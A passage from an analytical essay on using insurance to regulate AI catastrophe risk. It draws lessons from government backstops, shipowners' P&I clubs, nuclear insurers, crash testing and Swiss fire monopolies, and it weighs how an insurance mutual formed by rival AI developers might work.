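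How much the backstop weakens care depends on who would otherwise have paid. A developer that would go bankrupt at $20.5 billion already ignores any harm above that amount, so the backstop mainly moves the loss from victims to taxpayers. A richer developer would have paid more of the loss itself, so a free backstop combined with a cap on liability would give it less reason to be careful. In both cases, customers might use more AI if they see the cover as safe. The government could charge a fee based on risk, which Trout thinks could work like a tax on the danger if well designed. But the government would have to estimate risks that insurers had already refused to price.

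Trout and colleagues, who generally favour government involvement, warn that the American terrorism insurance scheme works in practice as a subsidy and may have made people less careful, according to CSIS. A law requiring insurance against AI catastrophes would also have to define them carefully in advance. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

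### Small companies and public regulators

The cost to small companies is a serious objection to the broad law. At the usual prices for technology errors-and-omissions insurance, a $100 million policy costs between $300,000 and $3 million a year. The refund company pays $120,000 for its $5 million policy and could hardly cause $100 million of harm. Lawmakers could base the required limit on how much a company uses AI, as Trout suggests for smaller developers. Exempting small companies entirely would be simpler, but they are often the ones that can't pay for the harm they cause.

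Lawmakers who try to spare small businesses the cost of insurance can weaken the incentive to be safe, as states did with fuel tanks. Gas stations protested that private insurance was expensive and hard to find, so states offered them cheap cover at a flat price. This helped the stations but removed much of their reason to replace old tanks. When Michigan ended its cover, insurance cost a typical station $1,000 to $3,000 more a year, and about the same share of stations closed as in Illinois. By then a private market had developed, and lawmakers could not assume that one would develop for AI.

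Another worry is that governments might leave safety to insurers and never build the expertise to regulate AI themselves. Trout takes this seriously but argues that insurance and regulation can support each other. For example, car insurers helped develop the airbag and then lobbied the government to require it. Insurers may also behave better if they know regulators could step in.

The two main precedents support using both public safety standards and compulsory insurance. Tank owners had to meet federal standards and prove that they had cover, and nuclear plants need a licence as well as insurance. Neither tank owners nor plant owners could avoid the public standards by finding a laxer insurer.

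## Do mutuals, pools and shared standards work better than competing insurers?

Insurers can also agree to limit competition. They can share large claims, promise not to undercut each other, or pay jointly for research and inspections. Shipowners' insurers have shared claims since 1899, so they have the longest record to study.

### How shipowners' clubs limit undercutting

Shipowners insure each other against liability for injuries, pollution and damaged cargo through mutuals called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Twelve clubs form the International Group of P&I Clubs, which covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs compete for members but share the cost of large claims. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) lists the current layers of cover.

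| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs together |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mainly reinsurers, under a contract the clubs buy jointly |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a further joint contract |

Sharing claims gives each club a reason to undercut the others. Suppose a badly run ship has a 4% chance each year of a $50 million claim, so its expected claims are $2 million a year. A club that pays the first $10 million and a tenth of the rest would bear $14 million of the loss, or $0.56 million a year on average. It could insure the ship for $1 million a year and expect a profit, while the other clubs would expect to lose $1.44 million a year. The formula for sharing claims takes account of each club's past record, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

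The clubs therefore agreed on a rule against undercutting. When a ship changes clubs, the new club must charge at least what the old one quoted, unless a committee of experts finds the old quote unreasonably high. Under the revision announced in the International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group publishes a revised Agreement* (2019), this restriction lasts 12 months from the ship's entry. The clubs argued in the International Group's *Review by the European Commission* that without the restriction they would have to keep cutting their rates to keep members, and that the pool would probably break up.

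So a careless shipowner can't escape a higher price by moving to another club. But it could still move to a club that charges the same and requires fewer repairs, so the clubs also share some safety conditions. *The role of P&I Clubs in raising shipping standards* (Carden, 2006) describes these conditions from a club manager's position. Every club refuses claims that arise because a ship broke the safety rules of the country where it is registered. Ships must also have a valid safety management certificate and approval from a recognised classification society, a private body that inspects hulls and machinery.

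Some clubs used to do their own inspections of ships aged 10 or more before accepting them, while others did so only from age 15. They eventually agreed to inspect every sea-going ship aged 12 or more that applies. Clubs can still set a lower age, and West P&I's *Condition surveys* sets it at 10.

Clubs also worried about having to share claims from ships they had refused to insure. According to the IOPC Funds' *Report on the First Meeting of the Fourth Intersessional Working Group* (2006), they were introducing a procedure for designating such ships as substandard. A club that insured a designated ship would pay the first $12 million of each claim instead of the usual $6 million. For a club with a tenth share of the pool, this would have raised the cost of a $50 million claim from $10.4 million to $15.8 million. An AI pool could similarly make an insurer keep more of the risk from a developer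 that had failed another insurer's audit.

### Have the clubs made ships safer?

Carden cites figures from the largest club, where the number of major claims caused by faulty structures or equipment fell steadily between 1987 and 2002, though their total value did not. Port inspections and international safety rules were also becoming stricter, so the clubs can take only part of the credit.

The clubs doubted that higher premiums would do much to deter bad operators. They told the IOPC Funds meeting that insurance was a small part of an owner's costs, and that they had found no direct link between substandard ships and bad claims records. They said most accidents involved good ships, and a poor ship might avoid claims by carrying cheap cargo in calm waters. The clubs therefore preferred to refuse bad ships altogether. This is a reasonable response to rare disasters, but it leaves the clubs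 relying on inspections whose results they couldn't match to claims.

Mutual insurance weakens the incentive that premiums give members to avoid accidents. Carden explains that clubs may spread the part of a loss above about $2 million across their members, so an owner never pays for a major accident in full through later premiums. A mutual that shares losses this way has to make up for the weaker incentive by checking its members.

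Owners can also leave the clubs, and even insurers with 90% of a market can't enforce standards on ships that manage to trade without them. Carden expected that an operator who found the clubs' demands uncomfortable would probably get cover from a commercial insurer instead. A large fleet now sails outside the clubs, though mostly for a different reason. IOPC Funds (2025) reports that sanctions have stopped many clubs from insuring ships that carry Russian crude oil as they once did. Georg Duncker's *P&I Report 2025/26* (2026) warns that a growing number of ageing ships sail without the clubs' cover, which raises concerns about their safety and about uninsured pollution.

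### Why European regulators allowed the agreement

Companies that hold most of a market would normally break competition law by agreeing on prices. The European Commission exempted the clubs' agreement for ten years in 1985, after making them allow lower quotes to owners who committed by September 30, almost five months before renewal, to switch clubs. Only one successful switch was ever made under this exception. Clubs could not quote accurately that early in the year, and a club that quoted too low could lose the pool's support for that ship for two years.

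The Commission objected again in 1997. The clubs then reduced the cover every club had to offer from about $18 billion to $4.25 billion, and let new clubs charge less if their administrative costs were lower. With these changes, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999* (1999) allowed the arrangement to continue.

The Commission's main reason was scale. Brokers and reinsurers told it that a group insuring 30% of the world's tonnage could get reinsurance up to $1.5 billion and one insuring 45% up to $2 billion, but cover above $3 billion would require more than half the world's tonnage. Only one group could be that large, so sharing claims did not eliminate a possible competitor. The Commission also accepted that clubs sharing claims needed some discipline over prices.

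However, the Commission found that the rule restricted competition when applied to the first $5 million of each claim, which each club then paid alone. These smaller claims made up 82% of the total by value. The Commission still exempted the rule because nobody could reliably separate the part of a quote that covered the first $5 million from the part that covered the shared costs above it. It said it would withdraw the exemption if the clubs' combined market share exceeded twice the minimum that one group needed, since the market would then have room for two groups.

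That exemption expired in 2009. The Commission opened another investigation the following year but closed it because the evidence did not confirm its concerns, according to its *Antitrust* (2012). The clubs did not get a new approval. European law had changed by then, and they could no longer apply for an individual exemption, as the UK P&I Club's *European Commission closes investigation* explains.

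Competition law has also made it harder for the clubs to enforce safety conditions. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Examen du régime international d'indemnisation* (2005) warned that if every club refused a tanker, its owner might accuse them of abusing a dominant position, and it asked governments to clarify the law. Because of privacy laws, the clubs' shared database recorded only which ships they had inspected and when, so a club considering a ship had to ask the shipowner for the inspection report.

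The scale argument could justify a pool for AI catastrophes that no insurer will cover alone, but it would not justify insurers agreeing on prices for the refund company's $5 million policy, which many of them can provide by themselves.

### Who made nuclear plants safer?

Two specialised insurers cover American nuclear plants. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability cover required by law, inspects plants and adjusts premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual that covers the owners' own losses, including damage to the plant, decontamination and the cost of replacement electricity.

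NEIL has a particularly strong reason to prevent accidents because they can damage its members' own plants. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, while liability claims came to about $71 million. An AI developer might suffer much less direct damage if its system helped someone attack a power grid, so an AI mutual would depend more on liability law to give its members a reason to prevent such harm.

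The most demanding inspections come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), not from either insurer. Plant owners set up INPO in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. NEIL considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor inspection can cost an owner money even if the plant has had no accident.

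Premiums probably influence owners much less than the cost of a shutdown does. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns almost $1 million a day. If an owner paid the average liability premium of $1.1 million a year, a 20% discount for a good rating would save less than the reactor earns in six hours. NEIL's premiums are a further incentive, but a regulator that can close the plant has far more power than either insurer.

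The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why that power matters. In the 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO repeatedly criticised the plant's management without getting it to change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the government had acted.

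Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90% and gives insurers much of the credit. Insurers probably helped by tying owners' costs to inspections. But public regulation and INPO developed over the same period, and the economist Catherine Hausman found that some measures of safety improved after plants moved from regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Nobody has separated the insurers' contribution from the effects of regulation, INPO and the change in ownership.

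### Sharing research while competing on price

Insurers can pay for research together and still compete for customers. In the earlier example, a strict insurer spent $2 million on finding good safeguards, so its first-year offer cost $4.3 million, compared with $4 million for the lax offer. If five insurers split the cost of the research equally, the strict offer would cost $2.7 million. A sixth insurer might still copy the results for free, but the other five could afford the research anyway.

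Trout and colleagues recommend several such arrangements for AI, including a shared database of incidents and a jointly funded safety research body. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. It tested electrical products and wrote standards for them. Manufacturers wanted its mark because insurers, building inspectors and shops looked for it.

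Underwriters Laboratories came to rely on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. This gave it a conflict of interest like that of any auditor paid by the companies it audits, although it also had a reputation to protect. Electrical fires would have been more common without some standards, but wiring codes and better equipment spread at the same time as its testing, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of how many fires the tests prevented.

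The evidence for crash tests is better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, introduced a frontal test in 1995 in which part of a car's front hits a barrier. It later studied real accidents and found that drivers of cars with the best rating were 46% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars with the worst. For its side-impact test, drivers of the best-rated cars were 70% less likely to die in crashes on the driver's side. The institute did this research itself, and people who buy safer cars may differ from other drivers in ways it did not measure, but the differences in death rates are large and the mechanism is clear.

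Trout links insurers' work on crash ratings and airbags to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven during the 20th century. The Centers for Disease Control dates that fall to between 1925 and 1997, so nearly all of it came before the 1995 crash test could have had much effect. The tests probably saved lives later. Insurers' lobbying for airbags may also have helped, but better roads, seat belts and federal standards account for much of the earlier fall.

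Crash ratings reach car buyers directly, so a manufacturer that fails the test may lose sales even if insurers ignore the rating. A public rating of AI agents might similarly persuade online shops to avoid a weak refund agent. It would do less to protect people who don't buy the product.

The anaesthesia closed-claims project is harder to assess. Since the mid-1980s, doctors working with the American Society of Anesthesiologists have studied insurers' files on finished malpractice claims. In many cases the patient had not been breathing properly, and the doctors judged that better monitoring could have prevented much of the harm. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986 and later added pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Trout and colleagues say the project contributed to a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to get.

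Other evidence makes the cause less certain. In 1993 Jakob Møller and colleagues reported a trial with more than 20,000 patients in which pulse oximeters detected far more cases of low oxygen but did not significantly reduce deaths or most complications. Deaths under anaesthesia are so rare that even this trial could have missed a useful reduction. In 2006 Frederick Cheney and colleagues found that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had been falling since 1975, and the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the monitors. The files still helped to explain how patients came to harm, but they cover only cases that led to claims, so they can't show how often a precaution works.

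AI insurers could learn from a similar project if they kept detailed logs and lawyers let them share the results. The certificates that AIUC now sells would also be easier to judge if researchers could compare them with pooled claims.

### Switzerland's public monopolies

Nineteen of Switzerland's 26 cantons require building owners to insure against fire and natural disasters with a public monopoly. Private insurers compete in the other seven. The economist Gebhard Kirchgässner compared the two systems and found lower premiums and losses in the cantons with monopolies.

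A monopoly insurer keeps the gains from preventing fires and spends little on advertising or brokers. The Swiss monopolies help pay for fire services and often influence building rules, so they can save money by stopping fires from spreading as well as by making individual houses safer.

The comparison is limited because cantons did not choose their systems at random, and several with private insurers are mountainous and face a greater danger from floods and avalanches. Some mountainous cantons have monopolies too, so geography may not explain the whole difference. Karl Epple and Roland Schäfer found that premiums rose in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, after European rules ended the public monopoly there in 1994. Their result supports Kirchgässner's on price but doesn't show that buildings became less safe.

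These monopolies also have the powers of a fire authority, which a private AI insurer would lack. Some of their apparent advantage may come from those powers rather than from being the only insurer. Building fires are also common enough for an insurer to learn which precautions work.

### What American antitrust law allows

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 protects the "business of insurance" from most federal antitrust law where states regulate it, except in cases of boycott, coercion or intimidation. Insurers may therefore share claims data or write common policy terms with less legal risk than other companies would face.

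The Supreme Court applied the boycott exception in a 1978 case involving St. Paul, the malpractice insurer. Doctors in Rhode Island alleged that three other insurers had agreed to refuse St. Paul's customers to force them to accept St. Paul's new policy terms. The court held that this could count as a boycott. In 1993 it ruled that insurers who jointly insist on particular terms for a policy are not engaged in a boycott, and that only refusing unrelated business to put pressure on someone counts as one.

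On that reasoning, several insurers could probably agree not to cover agents that issue refunds without human approval. They would face much more legal risk if they also refused to sell fire insurance to any company that used such an agent. State antitrust laws might still apply in both cases.

Trout notes that an AI mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. It would need published safety requirements, evidence that a rejected developer had failed to meet them, and preferably an independent appeal. When the shipowners' clubs refuse to reinsure an outside insurer, that insurer can appeal to three arbitrators. An AI mutual could use this process as a model.

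The act would not protect developers who used meetings of their mutual to agree on prices for their AI services or to delay a competitor's product, because that is not the business of insurance. An agreement to postpone dangerous models is harder to classify, because it could prevent a disaster and also protect the members' profits.

### What a single insurer could do badly

A sole insurer can charge more than its costs, but members of a mutual have less reason to worry about this than customers of a private monopoly, because the mutual returns any surplus to them. Trout also expects a joint underwriting association to have worse relations with its customers than a mutual would. Neither kind of insurer would have reason to insist on the developer's safeguards if the policy limit were still only $20 million.

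A sole insurer's mistakes would also apply to everyone. In 1781 the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual that Benjamin Franklin helped found, stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them because trees made fires harder to fight. Some owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a second mutual in 1784, which covered these houses for an extra charge. The new mutual's standard was looser, but the owners paid for the added danger. If the Contributionship had been a monopoly, they could not have kept both their trees and their insurance.

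A sole insurer may also prefer not to raise the usual level of care in the industry it covers, since courts tend to judge each company's negligence against that level. Suppose the insurer gives each developer $2 billion of cover against a failure with a 1% yearly chance. If victims can prove negligence in only 20% of cases, expected claims are $4 million a year per developer. Researchers then find a safeguard that halves the chance of failure, but courts come to treat any lapse in using it as negligent. If victims now win 60% of cases, expected claims rise to $6 million, even though half as many people suffer harm.

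Competing insurers have a reason to behave differently, because one that discovered the safeguard could give it to its own customers, and the higher standard would then hurt its rivals more. Courts can also find an industry's usual practice inadequate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held a tug owner responsible for not carrying working radios that would have received storm warnings, although most tugs did not have them.

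A no-fault rule would remove the conflict, because in the example the safeguard would cut expected claims from $20 million a year to $10 million. Trout therefore prefers to combine a specialised insurer with no-fault liability.

### Could rival AI developers run a mutual?

Trout argues that mutuals have the best record of combining lasting financial protection with effective private regulation. Members can put pressure on each other, and no single member controls the board. Suppose five developers each have $2 billion of cover and share all claims equally. Each can use the safeguard described earlier, which costs $5 million a year and halves a 1% yearly chance of disaster.

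| Who adopts the safeguard | Yearly saving in claims for one adopter | Yearly cost to it |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | $2 million | $5 million |
| All five developers | $10 million | $5 million |

No developer would pay for the safeguard on its own, because the other four would get four-fifths of the saving. But all five would gain from a rule that made everyone adopt it. The mutual could achieve the same result by charging each member for its own risk, if it could measure that risk well enough. Neither method would get members to pay for a safeguard that cost them $12 million each, even if it prevented $50 million of harm a year, because most of that harm would exceed their cover.

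Developers differ in safety and wealth. The safest might refuse to share claims with the most careless, and one as rich as Alphabet could insure itself instead. If such members left, the mutual would suffer from adverse selection. Compulsory membership would prevent that, but would also give existing members power over any new developer.

A mutual's members could use its safety standard to hold back smaller rivals without openly excluding them. Suppose the mutual's tests and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. Some of the cost might be necessary for safety, especially if the start-up's model were just as dangerous, but the members would still gain from making the tests more expensive than necessary. Fees that rise with use, and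 a subsidy for small developers' tests, would reduce the barrier without lowering the standard.

Nuclear plant owners had an easier task when they founded INPO than AI developers would have in forming a mutual. Most of the owners were electric utilities with regional monopolies, so they could show their faults to an engineer from another utility without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they would have good reason not to let a rival examine an unreleased model. Their mutual would need its own inspectors and strict limits on what those inspectors could tell other members.

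If there were only five members, three could outvote the other two. Those three might approve a weak standard because they were all behind schedule, or a strict one that only their own systems met. Independent directors could make both less likely, and a public regulator could set a minimum standard that the members could not relax.

Expelling a member would be the hardest decision for a mutual. If each developer paid $160 million a year, expulsion would cut the mutual's income by a fifth. It might also lead to an antitrust lawsuit. The expelled developer could keep operating uninsured unless a government stopped it.
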